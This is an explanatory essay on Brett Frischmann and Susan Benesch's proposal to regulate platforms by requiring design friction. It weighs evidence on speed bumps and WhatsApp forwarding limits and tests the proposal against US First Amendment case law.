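# Brett Frischmann's case for regulating digital and AI systems by adding friction

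## What Frischmann means by friction and why he wants more of it

In software design, friction is anything that makes an action take more time, effort or thought, such as a password or an "are you sure?" box. Designers have generally treated it as a defect. Brett Frischmann, a professor of law, business and economics at Villanova University, argues that they have removed too much of it, and that governments should sometimes make them put some back. He developed the legal side of the argument with Susan Benesch, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. Most of the measures they consider in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (2023) are small. A platform might briefly delay publishing a post, or check that a person understands the next click will share information with strangers.

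### The diagnosis behind the proposal

Frischmann had set out the underlying problem five years earlier in *Re-Engineering Humanity* (Frischmann and Selinger, 2018), written with Evan Selinger of the Rochester Institute of Technology. They use the term techno-social engineering for the ways technologies and social forces together shape how people think, perceive and act. In their view, such engineering is as old as tools, but smart devices and data-driven platforms have greatly extended its reach. Companies build these systems to maximise efficiency, speed and scale, and the systems run most smoothly when users respond quickly and predictably. So shoppers buy with one click, social media users tap a heart instead of writing a reply, and nearly everyone clicks "I agree" without reading the terms.

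Each of these responses is usually harmless and often rational on its own. In their book, Frischmann and Selinger argue that trillions of them together train people to act on cue and leave them with less and less practice at working out what they think or want. They also propose a reversed Turing test to detect when a person is behaving like a simple machine.

Frischmann and Selinger model the problem on the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by putting one more sheep on a shared pasture, and together they ruin it. In their version, the shared resource is a set of human capacities, such as reflection, sociability and free will. Unlike the herders, people often cannot tell whether they are choosing a habit or a company is imposing it on them. Frischmann and Selinger do not put all the blame on companies.

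Frischmann and Selinger discuss Oral Roberts University, which drew press attention in 2016 for requiring students to wear Fitbits, wrist-worn trackers that count steps and record heart rate, for physical education. Students had previously logged their exercise by hand. The privacy criticism soon faded because the university had consent forms and was collecting much the same data as before. But Frischmann and Selinger think the two tools are very different. A student with a journal has to plan, remember and decide what to write, including whether to record 21 minutes of jogging as 21, 20 or a dishonest 30, while a Fitbit removes those decisions. The journal is slower and less accurate, but they think it may still be the better tool for teaching judgment.

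Nobody measured how either tool affected the students, so the argument rests on plausibility. The closest evidence in the passage comes from research on note-taking. Writing by hand appears to help students understand concepts, perhaps because they cannot write everything down and have to choose. Frischmann and Benesch acknowledge a similar gap in their article, where they suspect that social media users tailor their posts to win clicks from near-strangers but call this a hypothesis that still needs testing.

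### Six maxims, and the laws that do not reach them

The 2023 article condenses the diagnosis into a list of design maxims that, according to Frischmann and Benesch, are familiar in law, economics and engineering alike. Digital systems, on this conventional view, ought to:

- maximise efficiency;
- minimise transaction costs;
- eliminate friction;
- connect with one another seamlessly;
- increase the speed, scale and scope of the interactions that run through them;
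- "democratize" something, be it commerce, news or speech.

Frischmann and Benesch grant that each maxim has surface appeal. But they object that people need some resistance to reconsider a decision, learn their own preferences or do the work of building trust. Seams between systems matter because they give people a chance to check what passes from one system to another. Growth in scale can shift burdens onto outsiders. They dismiss "democratize" as a buzzword. Infinite scrolling is an example of what the maxims produce in practice. The app loads new posts before the reader reaches the bottom, which removes a natural pause for the reader to think about leaving.

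Most proposals to rein in technology companies rely on antitrust, consumer protection, privacy or content moderation. Frischmann and Benesch accept that these matter but think they fall short. Antitrust law promotes competition, but even perfectly competitive digital markets would do a lot of harm to people outside the transaction. Consumer protection law treats people as buyers, so it covers a Nextdoor user's dealings with the company but not with the neighbours they argue with there. Privacy law, they say, does not adequately govern the hidden power to steer behaviour that personal data gives its holders, in part because data is so easy to share and reuse for new purposes. Content moderation deals with harmful posts on systems that companies have already designed to spread posts as widely as possible, and the companies do it piecemeal, under rules they keep changing.

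The antitrust point is hard to dispute. The consumer protection point is weaker, since consumer agencies can regulate interface design, and Frischmann and Benesch themselves observe that friction rules have tended to appear one at a time as consumer protection measures. Their criticism is stronger when applied to how consumer protection law frames the problem, because a law aimed at unfair dealing between a seller and a buyer will tend not to address a design's effects on everyone else.

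### Friction as a means

A branch that falls across a road in a storm and slows traffic is merely friction. A speed bump is friction-in-design, because somebody built it to slow traffic for a reason. In friction-in-design regulation, a government requires either such a measure or a result that such a measure is the best way to achieve. Many of these regulations exist offline, including requirements for food labels, age checks at bars and permits for marches.

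In their 2023 article, Frischmann and Benesch use "regulation" only for what the state does. This lets them discuss separately the friction that companies add on their own, sometimes for the public good and sometimes for their own benefit. Some legal scholars would blur the line between design and regulation, arguing that architecture and code constrain people whether or not a legislature has acted, and Frischmann and Benesch have done so in other work.

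Frischmann used to call his subject "friction-by-design", until Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, persuaded him that the phrase would confuse people. In "privacy-by-design", privacy is the goal, so the parallel phrase made friction sound like a goal too, which Frischmann does not think it is. Interviewed for Speculative Friction's *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, he described friction as resistance costs that often serve some useful social function, and pointed out that nobody argues for speed bumps every five yards. The article also quotes the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who said that a mechanical engineer who tried to eliminate all friction would seem insane, because what matters is having the right amount in the right place. Anyone who defends a particular measure therefore has to say what it is for and whether it works.

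### Six questions, asked of a speed bump

To compare measures that add friction, Frischmann and Benesch ask six questions about each: what type of friction it involves, how it directly affects the people who encounter it, how its architecture produces the friction, what purpose it serves, when it applies, and who governs it. They illustrate these questions with the speed bump.

A speed bump creates physical friction through drag on the tires, jolts to the passengers and wear on the car. Its direct effect depends on the driver. Drivers who take the bump too fast regret it, and those who expect this slow down beforehand or pick another street. The speed hump, a gentler version common on residential streets, is about 12 feet long and at most 4 inches high, according to *Vision zero*, an overview of road-safety measures. It pushes up harder on a vehicle the faster the vehicle moves. Colour and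 warning signs add to the effect.

A speed bump is meant to let different kinds of people share a street safely. Pedestrians and cyclists bear much of the risk of fast driving and can do little to avoid it except stay away, so the bump gives drivers a reason of their own to act as if that risk mattered. Unless the town buys removable rubber ones, bumps are a crude tool because they affect every vehicle at every hour, including after the school that justified them has closed.

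State and local governments decide when to use traffic calming, and some have detailed procedures for doing so. Pennsylvania's traffic handbook, which the article cites, recommends considering traffic calming for speeding only when more than 15 percent of drivers exceed the limit by more than 10 miles per hour. It also provides for a local advisory committee and for evaluation after installation.

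There is decent evidence that speed bumps work. Frischmann and Benesch write that research in many countries has found lower speeds and fewer pedestrian injuries and deaths, but the study they cite, by June Tester and colleagues in 2004, covers only Oakland, California. Tester's team matched 100 children hit by cars in their own neighbourhoods over five years with two children each of the same age and sex who had come to the emergency room the same day for another reason. If speed humps protect children, a smaller share of the injured children should live near one. After statistical adjustment, children living within a block of a hump had 53 percent lower odds of injury in their neighbourhood and 60 percent lower odds of injury in front of their home.

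O'Toole and Calongne raised two objections worth taking seriously in *Bumps in Study on Speed Humps*, a hostile commentary that the Georgia Public Policy Foundation published in 2006. First, only 49 of the 100 children were on their own block when the car hit them, and only six of those blocks had humps. Because these numbers are so small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.40 figure runs from 0.15 to 1.06, which is compatible with a very large benefit and, barely, with none. Second, they found it odd that a hump outside a child's home should seem to protect that child a quarter of a mile away. Perhaps nearby streets had humps too, or perhaps streets that get humps differ in other ways, and a study of this design has trouble distinguishing between these explanations.

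Better evidence came later from *Installation of speed humps and pedestrian-motor vehicle collisions in Toronto, Canada* (Rothman, Macpherson and colleagues, 2015), which compared collision rates before and after the city put speed humps on some 400 roads between 2000 and 2011. The rate of pedestrian collisions on those roads fell by 22 percent, with a confidence interval of roughly 9 to 34 percent, and for children it fell by more than 40 percent. On roads without humps, the number of collisions fell by 9 percent over the same years. However, an earlier review that pooled 14 controlled studies of area-wide traffic calming had found no effect on pedestrian collisions, and the Toronto team could not rule out that drivers had switched to neighbouring streets and that some collisions now happened there instead.

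Frischmann and Benesch acknowledge that speed bumps also harm some road users. They quote the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who lists drivers who cannot afford good shock absorbers, cyclists who were never speeding, and ambulances and fire engines with a legal right to speed. One reviewer of the article complained that residents get bumps installed on main roads to the detriment of everyone passing through. Frischmann and Benesch agree that there are trade-offs and suggest in a footnote that somebody might compare the distribution of speed bumps with that of potholes, but they say the matter is beyond their scope.

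O'Toole and Calongne assert that the harm speed humps cause by delaying emergency vehicles far outweighs any benefit. Toronto addresses this by keeping humps off emergency and transit routes, Rothman and colleagues report. A mandatory delay online would need a similar exemption for urgent messages, which Frischmann and Benesch do not work out.

### Friction that checks who may enter

Frischmann and Benesch call the CAPTCHA (Completely Automated Public Turing Test to Tell Computers and Humans Apart) a digital cousin of the speed bump, but concede in a footnote that it may have more in common with a police sobriety checkpoint. A website presents a small task, such as classifying some images, and admits the visitor only after a correct answer. The checkpoint is the better comparison, because the task is meant to keep out automated software by verifying that the visitor is a person, and the few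 seconds everybody loses are incidental.

A driver willing to accept the jolt can still speed over a bump, whereas a CAPTCHA keeps out a bot that fails it. The law professor Mark Lemley suggested this distinction between friction that gives people time to reflect but leaves the decision to them, and friction that falls on everyone in order to enforce a prohibition on a few. Speed bumps and CAPTCHAs also differ in who governs them. A website's owner can install a CAPTCHA without consulting a public body such as a traffic committee, and the company that supplies the test may control the data that visitors generate by solving it.

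A test of eligibility can also exclude the wrong people. A task that briefly delays most visitors may be much harder, or impossible, for someone with a visual or cognitive disability. Frischmann and Benesch acknowledge this, again in a footnote, but only point to work by the World Wide Web Consortium on alternatives. None of their six questions directly addresses who bears the burden, so an analyst has to raise it under direct effects or unintended impacts, where it is easy to overlook. This seems a real omission in a scheme meant to compare measures.

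### Friction that serves the company

Frischmann's favourite example of self-serving friction is the iPhone's master switch for location tracking. As he described it in 2021, the user turned tracking on by touching a green button once. To turn it off, the user touched the button, got a warning that this would disable location services for every app, and then had to touch the red words "Turn Off" to confirm.

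This design looks trivial by most of the six questions because it consists of an extra step, some small text and a colour, but its purpose matters more. Frischmann and Benesch argue that it makes choosing privacy take more effort than allowing tracking, and that people tend to keep a setting once they have it. Apple alone decides how the switch works. The company has since added a permission prompt for each app, though in 2023 Frischmann and Benesch described the master switch as unchanged.

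Frischmann stops short of calling the switch a dark pattern, the usual term for an interface that coerces, steers or deceives users into unintended and possibly harmful choices. The steering is visible, and an easy route to location services suits many users, which he thinks is how such designs escape scrutiny.

He and Benesch would have regulators require friction in some places and limit its one-sided use in others, so "more friction" is a slightly misleading summary of what he wants. A common example of one-sided friction is a subscription that takes one click to start but much longer to cancel. In July, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2026) announced a final "click-to-cancel" rule in *Mamdani Administration Announces Landmark Consumer Protection Rules to Ban Subscription Traps*, meant to ensure that customers can cancel services easily. The rule takes effect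 on October 1, 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). It removes friction and belongs to ordinary consumer protection law, but it addresses the same problem as the iPhone example, in which a company makes some choices easy and others hard to suit itself.

### Costs to measure and a goal to pin down

Frischmann and Benesch concede that every measure of this kind takes somebody's time, that too much friction would probably bring the digital economy to a halt, and that even working out the right amount is expensive. Critics might say that higher transaction costs are bound to reduce efficiency and hold back innovation. Frischmann and Benesch answer that the same could be said of speed bumps, and that anyone who objects should measure the losses and weigh them against the social benefits.

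It is reasonable to ask for evidence of friction's drawbacks, but its benefits need evidence too. Frischmann and Benesch acknowledge that hardly anyone has studied digital friction rigorously outside research on privacy and security. Companies that introduce it, as WhatsApp did when it limited message forwarding, sometimes act hastily and usually keep their findings private. Even after decades of studies, road engineers still disagree about speed humps. Frischmann and Benesch call for a large public research effort, and their reply to concerns about drawbacks will be incomplete until someone carries it out.

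They also expect many readers to find their goal too abstract for policy. They justify friction by its value for "capabilities essential to human flourishing", such as free will, autonomy and the ability to relate to others. They give four reasons for not answering this objection. First, a proper answer would be too long for a law review article. Second, it would distract from their main aim of widening the range of rules that people consider. Third, any real proposal will need to be judged in its own context, so ranking values in the abstract is of little use. Fourth, American free-speech law already imposes some discipline, because a court will ask what interest the government is pursuing and how closely the rule fits it.

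Lack of space and fear of distraction are only reasons to postpone the question. Judging each proposal in context is sensible, but a regulator still has to know what would count as success, whether that is fewer false posts, longer pauses, or something harder to observe, such as better judgment. The appeal to free-speech law is the weakest reason. A court applying the First Amendment decides whether a government may impose a rule, not whether the rule's benefits outweigh its burdens. The doctrine also gives no guidance where it doesn't apply, and Frischmann and Benesch themselves suggest that some friction, such as a required step of deliberation before an online contract, might not trigger First Amendment review.

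## The argument that friction rules can satisfy the First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. It does not bind private companies, so a platform can choose to delay its users' posts without violating it. But a law that requires the delay must satisfy the First Amendment, because posting is speech and because the platform may argue that the design of its product is speech too.

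Frischmann and Benesch expect that a law requiring limits on message forwarding, or alerts before sharing, would face an immediate court challenge, and that judges would probably strike it down under prevailing views of the First Amendment. Like a number of other scholars, they call this problem "First Amendment Lochnerism", after *Lochner v. New York* (1905), a now widely reviled decision in which the Supreme Court relied on freedom of contract to overturn a state law that stopped bakeries from making employees work more than 10 hours a day or 60 a week. The comparison suggests that companies now use free speech to defeat regulation as employers once used freedom of contract. Frischmann and Benesch worry more that the companies' record of success discourages people from even considering new rules for interfaces.

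They reply that a friction rule governs how speech travels and leaves people free to say what they like. If the rule is also content neutral, meaning that it does not single out speech by topic or message and was not adopted because of what the speech says, they argue that courts should apply intermediate scrutiny, and that many friction rules could pass that test.

Under strict scrutiny, the usual test for content-based laws, the government must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Under intermediate scrutiny, a significant interest is enough, and the government need not have chosen the least restrictive means. Frischmann and Benesch quote the legal scholar Leslie Kendrick, who observed that almost all laws fail strict scrutiny and almost all pass intermediate scrutiny.

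Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, had already doubted that even content-neutral measures would survive a First Amendment challenge, Frischmann and Benesch report. She was assessing the Nudge Act, a 2022 Senate bill under which federal agencies would have studied measures such as screen-time alerts and prompts before sharing, then turned the results into rules. Kyle Langvardt, another law professor, had suggested the comparison with time, place and manner restrictions before Frischmann and Benesch did. He thinks it absurd that a guarantee of free speech should put a few corporate heads in charge of public discourse. He also foresaw that companies would defend their architecture and algorithms as speech.

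### Parades, tents, concerts and signs

The phrase "time, place, and manner" entered Supreme Court doctrine through a dispute over sidewalks in Manchester, New Hampshire. Groups of 15 to 20 Jehovah's Witnesses had walked along them in single file with placards and leaflets, without the parade licence that state law required, and were fined. In *Cox v. New Hampshire* (1941), the Court unanimously upheld the law, which the state's supreme court had interpreted as entitling applicants to a licence if the time, place and manner of their march would not unduly disturb the public. Charles Evans Hughes reasoned that a city's power over marches follows from its power over its streets, and that nobody can enjoy civil liberties without public order. Frischmann and Benesch think this reasoning applies at least as well online, where abuse can reach far more people with far less effort than a march takes.

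In *Clark v. Community for Creative Non-Violence* (1984), protesters wanted to sleep in symbolic tent cities in Washington parks to draw attention to homelessness. The National Park Service refused permission under a rule against camping outside designated campgrounds. The Supreme Court sided with the Park Service because the rule had nothing to do with the protesters' message, helped keep the parks attractive and intact, and left the protesters many other ways to make their case.

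Five years later, in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Court upheld New York City's requirement that public concerts use the city's own sound system and technician, which kept the volume under control. It repeated the test from *Clark*, now usually called the *Ward* test. The government may restrict the time, place or manner of speech if the restriction:

- has a justification that does not refer to the content of the speech;
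- is narrowly tailored to serve a significant government interest;
- leaves open ample alternative channels for communicating the information.

The Court added that a narrowly tailored rule doesn't have to be the least restrictive one. This helps defenders of friction rules, because a critic can nearly always think of a shorter delay or a gentler prompt.

Courts long disagreed about how to tell whether a law was content neutral. Some looked at whether its text treated kinds of speech differently, and others looked at why the government had passed it. The Supreme Court tried to reconcile the two approaches in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). The town of Gilbert, Arizona, had cited a church for signs advertising the times of its services, under an ordinance that restricted directional signs for events much more than political or ideological signs. The town said it cared about traffic safety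 and appearance, and two lower courts accepted this.

Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Reed*, judges first look at a law's text. If the law applies to speech because of its topic, idea or message, it is content based, even if the legislature's motive was innocent. If the text passes, judges consider the law's purpose. The law is still content based if the government cannot justify it without referring to content, or adopted it because it disagreed with a message. A five-second delay on every post would pass the first step, but the same delay applied only to posts about elections would fail, even if the legislature just wanted calmer elections.

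Some justices who agreed with the outcome in *Reed* worried that the test would endanger ordinary laws, such as those on food and drug labels. The Court softened the test slightly in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022). Austin had different rules for signs on a business's own premises and signs elsewhere, so an official had to read a sign to know which rules applied. Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the majority, thought that calling the ordinance content based for that reason was too extreme. Clarence Thomas, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the majority had strayed from *Reed*. By the majority's reasoning, a friction rule could probably depend on whether a post contains a link, or on how often people have forwarded a message, as long as it didn't depend on the topic.

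All of these disputes arose in physical places, and *Cox* rested on a city's control of its own streets, whereas apps are privately owned. Frischmann and Benesch answer in a footnote that sign and zoning ordinances are also time, place and manner restrictions and apply to private property.

Stronger support came later, in the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Congress had banned distributing or updating TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent gave up control of the American operation. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It then restated *Reed*'s two steps and found the law content neutral, because the government wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users. It upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, relying on *Ward* for the meaning of narrow tailoring. The Court also noted that TikTok could not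 escape the law by changing its speech, just as a user could not avoid a uniform delay by changing what they say.

The second step of the argument therefore works for a private platform, whether or not anyone calls the rule a time, place and manner restriction. The case is an imperfect precedent for friction rules, though, because national security was at stake, and the justices deferred heavily to Congress and stressed that their analysis was narrow.

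### Attention as a shared pasture

Frischmann and Benesch think the First Amendment cases are really about freedom of reach, meaning access to other people's attention, since a person can speak without disturbing anyone. In *Ward*, the neighbours objected to the volume of the music, which carried it to people who did not want to hear it. People who distinguish freedom of speech from "freedom of reach" usually make a different point, that nobody is entitled to an audience.

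On this view, time, place and manner restrictions are rules for sharing limited resources. "Time" offline usually means an hour of the day, as in a ban on noise at night, but online it can mean how long an action takes. A digital "place" is also crowded, because some posts are always easier to see than others. "Manner" covers the tools platforms have built to extend reach, such as livestreaming and reposting.

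To show where the model fits, they extend the story of the overgrazed pasture, in which the problem is crowding. If herders bring donkeys as well as sheep and the two fight, different kinds of users are in conflict. The animals' smells can also affect people outside the pasture. Time, place and manner restrictions suit the crowding and the fighting. Permits can limit how many groups march on one day, and a volume limit lets concertgoers share a park with people who want quiet. The restrictions are poorly suited to the smells, which correspond to the benefit or harm a message itself produces, because a government can rarely regulate those effects without judging the content.

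Frischmann and Benesch advise companies to adopt the model even if no law requires it. Companies now distribute attention without a consistent theory, through rankings and interfaces that outsiders can hardly see. Users struggle to learn how widely a platform has shown a post, or how that compares with other people's posts, whereas they would notice a locked door or a torn-down poster. Companies that followed the model would protect their users' reach while sparing everyone else the online equivalent of late-night noise. Voluntary adoption avoids the constitutional problem, but Frischmann and Benesch themselves observe that market incentives steer companies away from friction.

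### When the interface itself is speech

If a company's design choices are expression, a rule about them interferes with the company's speech as well as its users'. Frischmann and Benesch accept that courts have treated some software features as speech, but deny that protection can extend to every decision about technology. Returning to the iPhone's location switch, they argue that a regulator could require grey buttons because a settings menu is functional, whereas telling a painter which colours to use would interfere with expression. They add that if the menu is expression at all, it is commercial speech, which generally gets less protection.

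The Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) complicates this answer. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large platforms moderate content, and Texas barred them from removing, demoting or labelling posts because of their viewpoint. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had focused on the platforms' main feeds and ignored everything else the laws might cover. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, also wrote that Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage are expressive products because the companies select, rank and label posts under their own standards, much as an editor puts together an opinion page. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court did not need to say this to decide the case.

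Kagan also told the lower courts to examine each function separately. Passing on direct messages may involve too little editorial choice to create an expressive product. The Court did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a concurrence, Amy Coney Barrett described a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide which posts are hateful. She asked whether a human would then have made the kind of choice that the First Amendment protects.

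A limit on forwarding private messages looks fairly safe under this approach, while a rule about how a feed ranks posts would interfere with what *Moody* protects. A rule that interrupts infinite scrolling falls somewhere between. A company could argue that the endless feed is part of its expression, and a state could reply that a pause leaves every post in its place. Even if the state won that argument, the rule would still need to be content neutral, because a delay burdens the people who post whether or not the platform is speaking.

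Alerts raise a further difficulty because a law that dictates their wording compels speech. The *Ward* test concerns restrictions on speech, so it does not settle whether a law may compel it. Courts judge some required disclosures under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). As Thomas summarised it in *Moody*, the government may require factual information in commercial advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception. A disclosure rule fails if it unduly burdens speech. The Supreme Court told the lower courts to apply this standard to provisions that required platforms to explain why they had removed a post, but the companies had not contested its use. Thomas wants the Court to reconsider *Zauderer*.

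A box that reads "Post this now?" carries hardly any message. An estimate of how many people will see a post is at least factual, though it is unclear whether *Zauderer* applies beyond advertisements to ordinary users' posts. A notice that a post may be misleading is much harder to defend. Frischmann and Benesch concede that a required warning would not be content neutral if sensitive content triggered it. They suggest that platforms could show alerts at random. That would make the trigger neutral, but it would not answer an objection to the warning's wording.

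### The trouble with misinformation as a purpose

Frischmann and Benesch's argument is weakest where it defends limits on forwarding as a way to reduce false information. They write that a government would have a substantial interest in reducing "virality and the spread of false information", and that this could support such a limit. If the limit depends only on how often people have forwarded a message, its text is content-neutral. Under *Reed*, however, judges must also consider the law's purpose, and false information is a kind of content. A legislature that slows every message in order to slow the false ones will have trouble justifying the law without referring to what the messages say. Frischmann and Benesch's pasture example supports the same objection. The harm in a false rumour comes largely from what it says, and they think time, place and manner restrictions handle that kind of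 harm badly.

The same limit could have a better justification, such as reducing crowding or giving people a moment to think before they share anything at all. If the legislature also wanted to reduce misinformation, the outcome would be uncertain. In *TikTok*, the government wanted to protect data, but it also feared that China would secretly alter what Americans saw. The Supreme Court declined to say which level of scrutiny applies when a law has both content-neutral and content-based justifications. It found that Congress would have passed this law for data protection alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, had serious doubts that the law was content neutral.

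Lawmakers can weaken a law's defense by what they say about its purpose. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court quoted the sponsor of Texas's law, who had complained of "West Coast oligarchs" silencing conservatives. The Court concluded that Texas wanted to change the mix of views on the platforms, which was not a valid interest even under intermediate scrutiny. It added that many other interests relating to social media could pass, so supporters of a friction law would be wise to choose one and build a record around it.

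*Moody* also limits how a government can use the theory of reach. Frischmann and Benesch want time, place and manner restrictions to distribute attention more equitably than companies do now. Kagan accepted that governments may act against unequal opportunities to speak, for instance by enforcing competition law, but not by restricting some speakers to make others relatively louder. A cap that applies to everyone would follow this rule, but a delay imposed on popular accounts to help obscure ones get noticed probably would not.

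### Delays with no way around them

A rule that covers every platform may have trouble meeting *Ward*'s third requirement, that speakers have ample alternative channels, because a user who dislikes the delay cannot go elsewhere. Frischmann and Benesch answer that friction usually makes communication slower or less convenient, not impossible. That seems right for short delays. In *Ward*, performers all had to use New York City's sound system, but they could still play. In *TikTok*, the Supreme Court repeated its particular concern about laws that close off an entire medium. A few seconds' wait does not do that, though an hour's wait might for someone reporting live from a protest.

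Exempting urgent messages could undo the rule's neutrality, because software would have to judge urgency from a message's content. Exempting particular senders, such as emergency services, might be safer. In *TikTok*, the Court allowed a law to treat one speaker differently because of a special characteristic, as long as the distinction did not conceal a preference about content.

The government would also have to show that the delay is narrowly tailored. Frischmann and Benesch admit that it would be hard to justify five seconds rather than two. The Court in *TikTok* gave Congress latitude to choose among solutions, but only where it had reasonable findings backed by substantial evidence. This requirement is a problem for friction rules because little public research yet exists on their effects.

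In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires online friction. Commercial websites must verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of the sites' material is sexual and harmful to minors. Although the law singles out a kind of content, six justices applied intermediate scrutiny. Justice Thomas reasoned that states may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, and that this power includes checking ages. He concluded that the law burdens adults only incidentally, because they have a right to see the material but no right to avoid the age check.

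Howe (2025) reports in *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites* that Kagan dissented and would have applied strict scrutiny because the law impedes adults' access to speech that is constitutionally protected for them, based on the speech's content. The Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a hostile commentary, criticizes the ruling partly for letting burdens and bans fall under different levels of scrutiny.

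If later courts read the decision that broadly, it would greatly help friction rules, since nearly all of them burden speech rather than ban it. The majority's reasoning is narrower. It relies on Texas's power to keep this material from minors, for whom the First Amendment does not protect it. A state that wanted to delay political posts or attach warnings to medical claims would have no such power to rely on. Its law would probably face strict scrutiny, and the Supreme Court said in *Paxton* that only one law had ever triggered and survived strict scrutiny in a First Amendment case.

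## The proposed platform rules, tested against evidence and court rulings

Frischmann and Benesch end their article with a set of possible rules to show how much a legislature could consider without judging what anyone says. They don't defend each one as a finished proposal.

| Rule | Trigger | Friction | Purpose | Their verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay by geography | Traffic crosses a state or national border | A fixed wait, such as five seconds | Slow viral spread and allow oversight at the border | Content neutral, but might struggle under intermediate scrutiny |
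| Delay by social distance | Sender and recipient are weakly connected or strangers | Seconds for weak ties, minutes for strangers, nothing for close ties | Give people time to think about what they send and to whom | Plausibly content neutral, with a stronger case if it covers only strangers |
| Limit on mass forwarding | Users have already forwarded a message a set number of times | Extra steps to reach more chats | Slow viral spread and false information | Plausible, and comparable to volume limits |
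| Alerts and checks before sharing | Every post, or a random sample | A pop-up to clear or a question to answer | Support informed choice and interrupt automatic clicking | Content neutral if the trigger ignores content |
| Interface rules | A user opens a settings menu, scrolls a feed or makes a choice | Grey menus, pauses in the feed, no preset option | Counter designs that steer users | Could qualify as manner restrictions |

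### Delays by distance

Frischmann and Benesch say two of their examples are politically unfeasible, would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny, and serve only to mark the outer boundary of the idea. They don't say which two, but the description best fits the two versions of the five-second delay on international traffic, which they call "seemingly far-fetched". One version would apply to internet providers and the other to platforms that carry users' posts.

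Either version would be neutral, since it would treat all speakers and messages alike, but the delay would disrupt too much else. Frischmann and Benesch mention in a footnote that internet phone calls suffer once delays exceed 100 to 200 milliseconds. Five seconds is at least 25 times as long, so a delay on all traffic would make international calls over the internet practically impossible. Many web pages would slow down by more than five seconds, because a browser and a server usually exchange several messages before a page appears.

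They also hope that a border delay would create a "governance seam", Frischmann and Paul Ohm's term for a boundary where friction makes oversight and decisions possible. This purpose deserves more suspicion than they give it, because a government that can hold all foreign traffic for five seconds is well placed to inspect or block some of it.

The delay based on social distance is less extreme. Frischmann and Benesch argue that instant messages to strangers help posts go viral, leave people open to manipulation and may hinder trust. They accept that weak ties have social and economic value, but say this doesn't justify instant messages between people who barely know each other. They also insist that the rule would be neutral because it depends on the connection between speaker and listener, regardless of who they are or what they say.

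They are probably right about the text of such a rule, but its effects would be uneven. Messages in a family chat would arrive as quickly as before, while posts by a local reporter whose readers are nearly all strangers would take minutes to reach them. Platforms would also have to estimate how close every pair of users is, presumably by analysing their contacts and messages, which is an awkward requirement for a rule meant to limit data-driven influence. Frischmann and Benesch treat the measurement of social distance as an open research question.

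### What forwarding limits achieve

The limit on mass forwarding has the longest record in practice. After false rumours on WhatsApp about child kidnapping led to lynchings in India in 2017 and 2018, the company limited how many chats a user there could forward a message to at once. It later extended a limit of five chats worldwide. In April 2020, after people in Britain set fire to phone masts over a rumour linking 5G to COVID-19, WhatsApp cut the limit to one chat at a time for messages that users had already forwarded at least five times.

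WhatsApp then reported a 70 percent fall in the spread of "highly forwarded" messages. Frischmann and Benesch place this fall before the 2020 tightening, but the story they cite for the tightening is dated April 7, 2020, and the one for the fall is dated April 27. The 70 percent figure therefore describes the one-chat limit, not the looser rule before it.

The figure is weak evidence for a legislature to rely on. The company compared the periods before and after the change, with no control group, over less than three weeks in the first wave of a pandemic. It also counted all heavily forwarded messages together, so the figure can't be used to tell whether false ones fell by more or less than true ones.

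The one-chat limit could still have a large effect. Suppose a message has already reached the threshold, and one person in each chat that receives it forwards it. If each person forwards it to five chats, the first four rounds produce 5, 25, 125 and 625 new copies. If each forwards it to one chat, every round produces only one new copy.

However, the rule limits only the number of chats per forward, so someone can still select the same message again and send it to a second chat. If everyone forwards the message twice, the fourth round produces 16 copies, and if everyone forwards it three times, it produces 81. At five times, it produces 625, the same as under the five-chat limit. The four rounds together then produce 780 copies, which takes 156 forwards under the five-chat limit and 780 under the one-chat limit. That extra effort probably deters casual forwarders but does much less to stop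 a political campaign with volunteers.

Frischmann and Benesch also cite a 2019 study by Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues, who simulated the earlier limits using data from WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The researchers found that the limits could delay the spread of a message considerably but could not stop highly viral content.

*Fact and Friction* (Gordon-Tapiero, Ohm and Ramaswami, 2023), a technical and policy analysis of WhatsApp's forwarding limits, confirmed many of the company's claims about how the limits work but also found many ways around them. The simplest is to copy the text into a new message, which has no forwarding history. This also casts doubt on the 70 percent figure, because WhatsApp's count leaves out rumours that spread by copying.

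A law modelled on WhatsApp's rule would need to specify what counts as the same message. Including copied text would close one loophole, but the app would have to compare what users write, which is hard to reconcile with keeping messages private and applying the rule regardless of content.

### Prompts, warnings and fatigue

Twitter's best-known prompt appeared when a user was about to retweet an article without having opened it on Twitter, and asked whether they wanted to open it first. The prompt depended only on whether the user had opened the link, so a law requiring it could be content neutral. In September 2020, Twitter said that people opened articles 40 percent more often after seeing the prompt. Frischmann and Benesch describe this as more reading, but Twitter could observe only that people had opened the article. The result also doesn't show whether they went on to share better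 articles.

There is better evidence that a warning must interrupt people to be effective. Frischmann and Benesch cite security research in which a passive browser warning, such as a change of colour, could fail to protect users, while warnings that demanded a response helped. Ben Kaiser and colleagues extended this work to disinformation in 2021. In a laboratory study with a simulated search task, participants routinely ignored warnings placed beside the content. They noticed warnings that covered the page until they responded, and often looked for another source after seeing them. A follow-up with online workers tested eight interrupting designs and confirmed that these changed people's behaviour.

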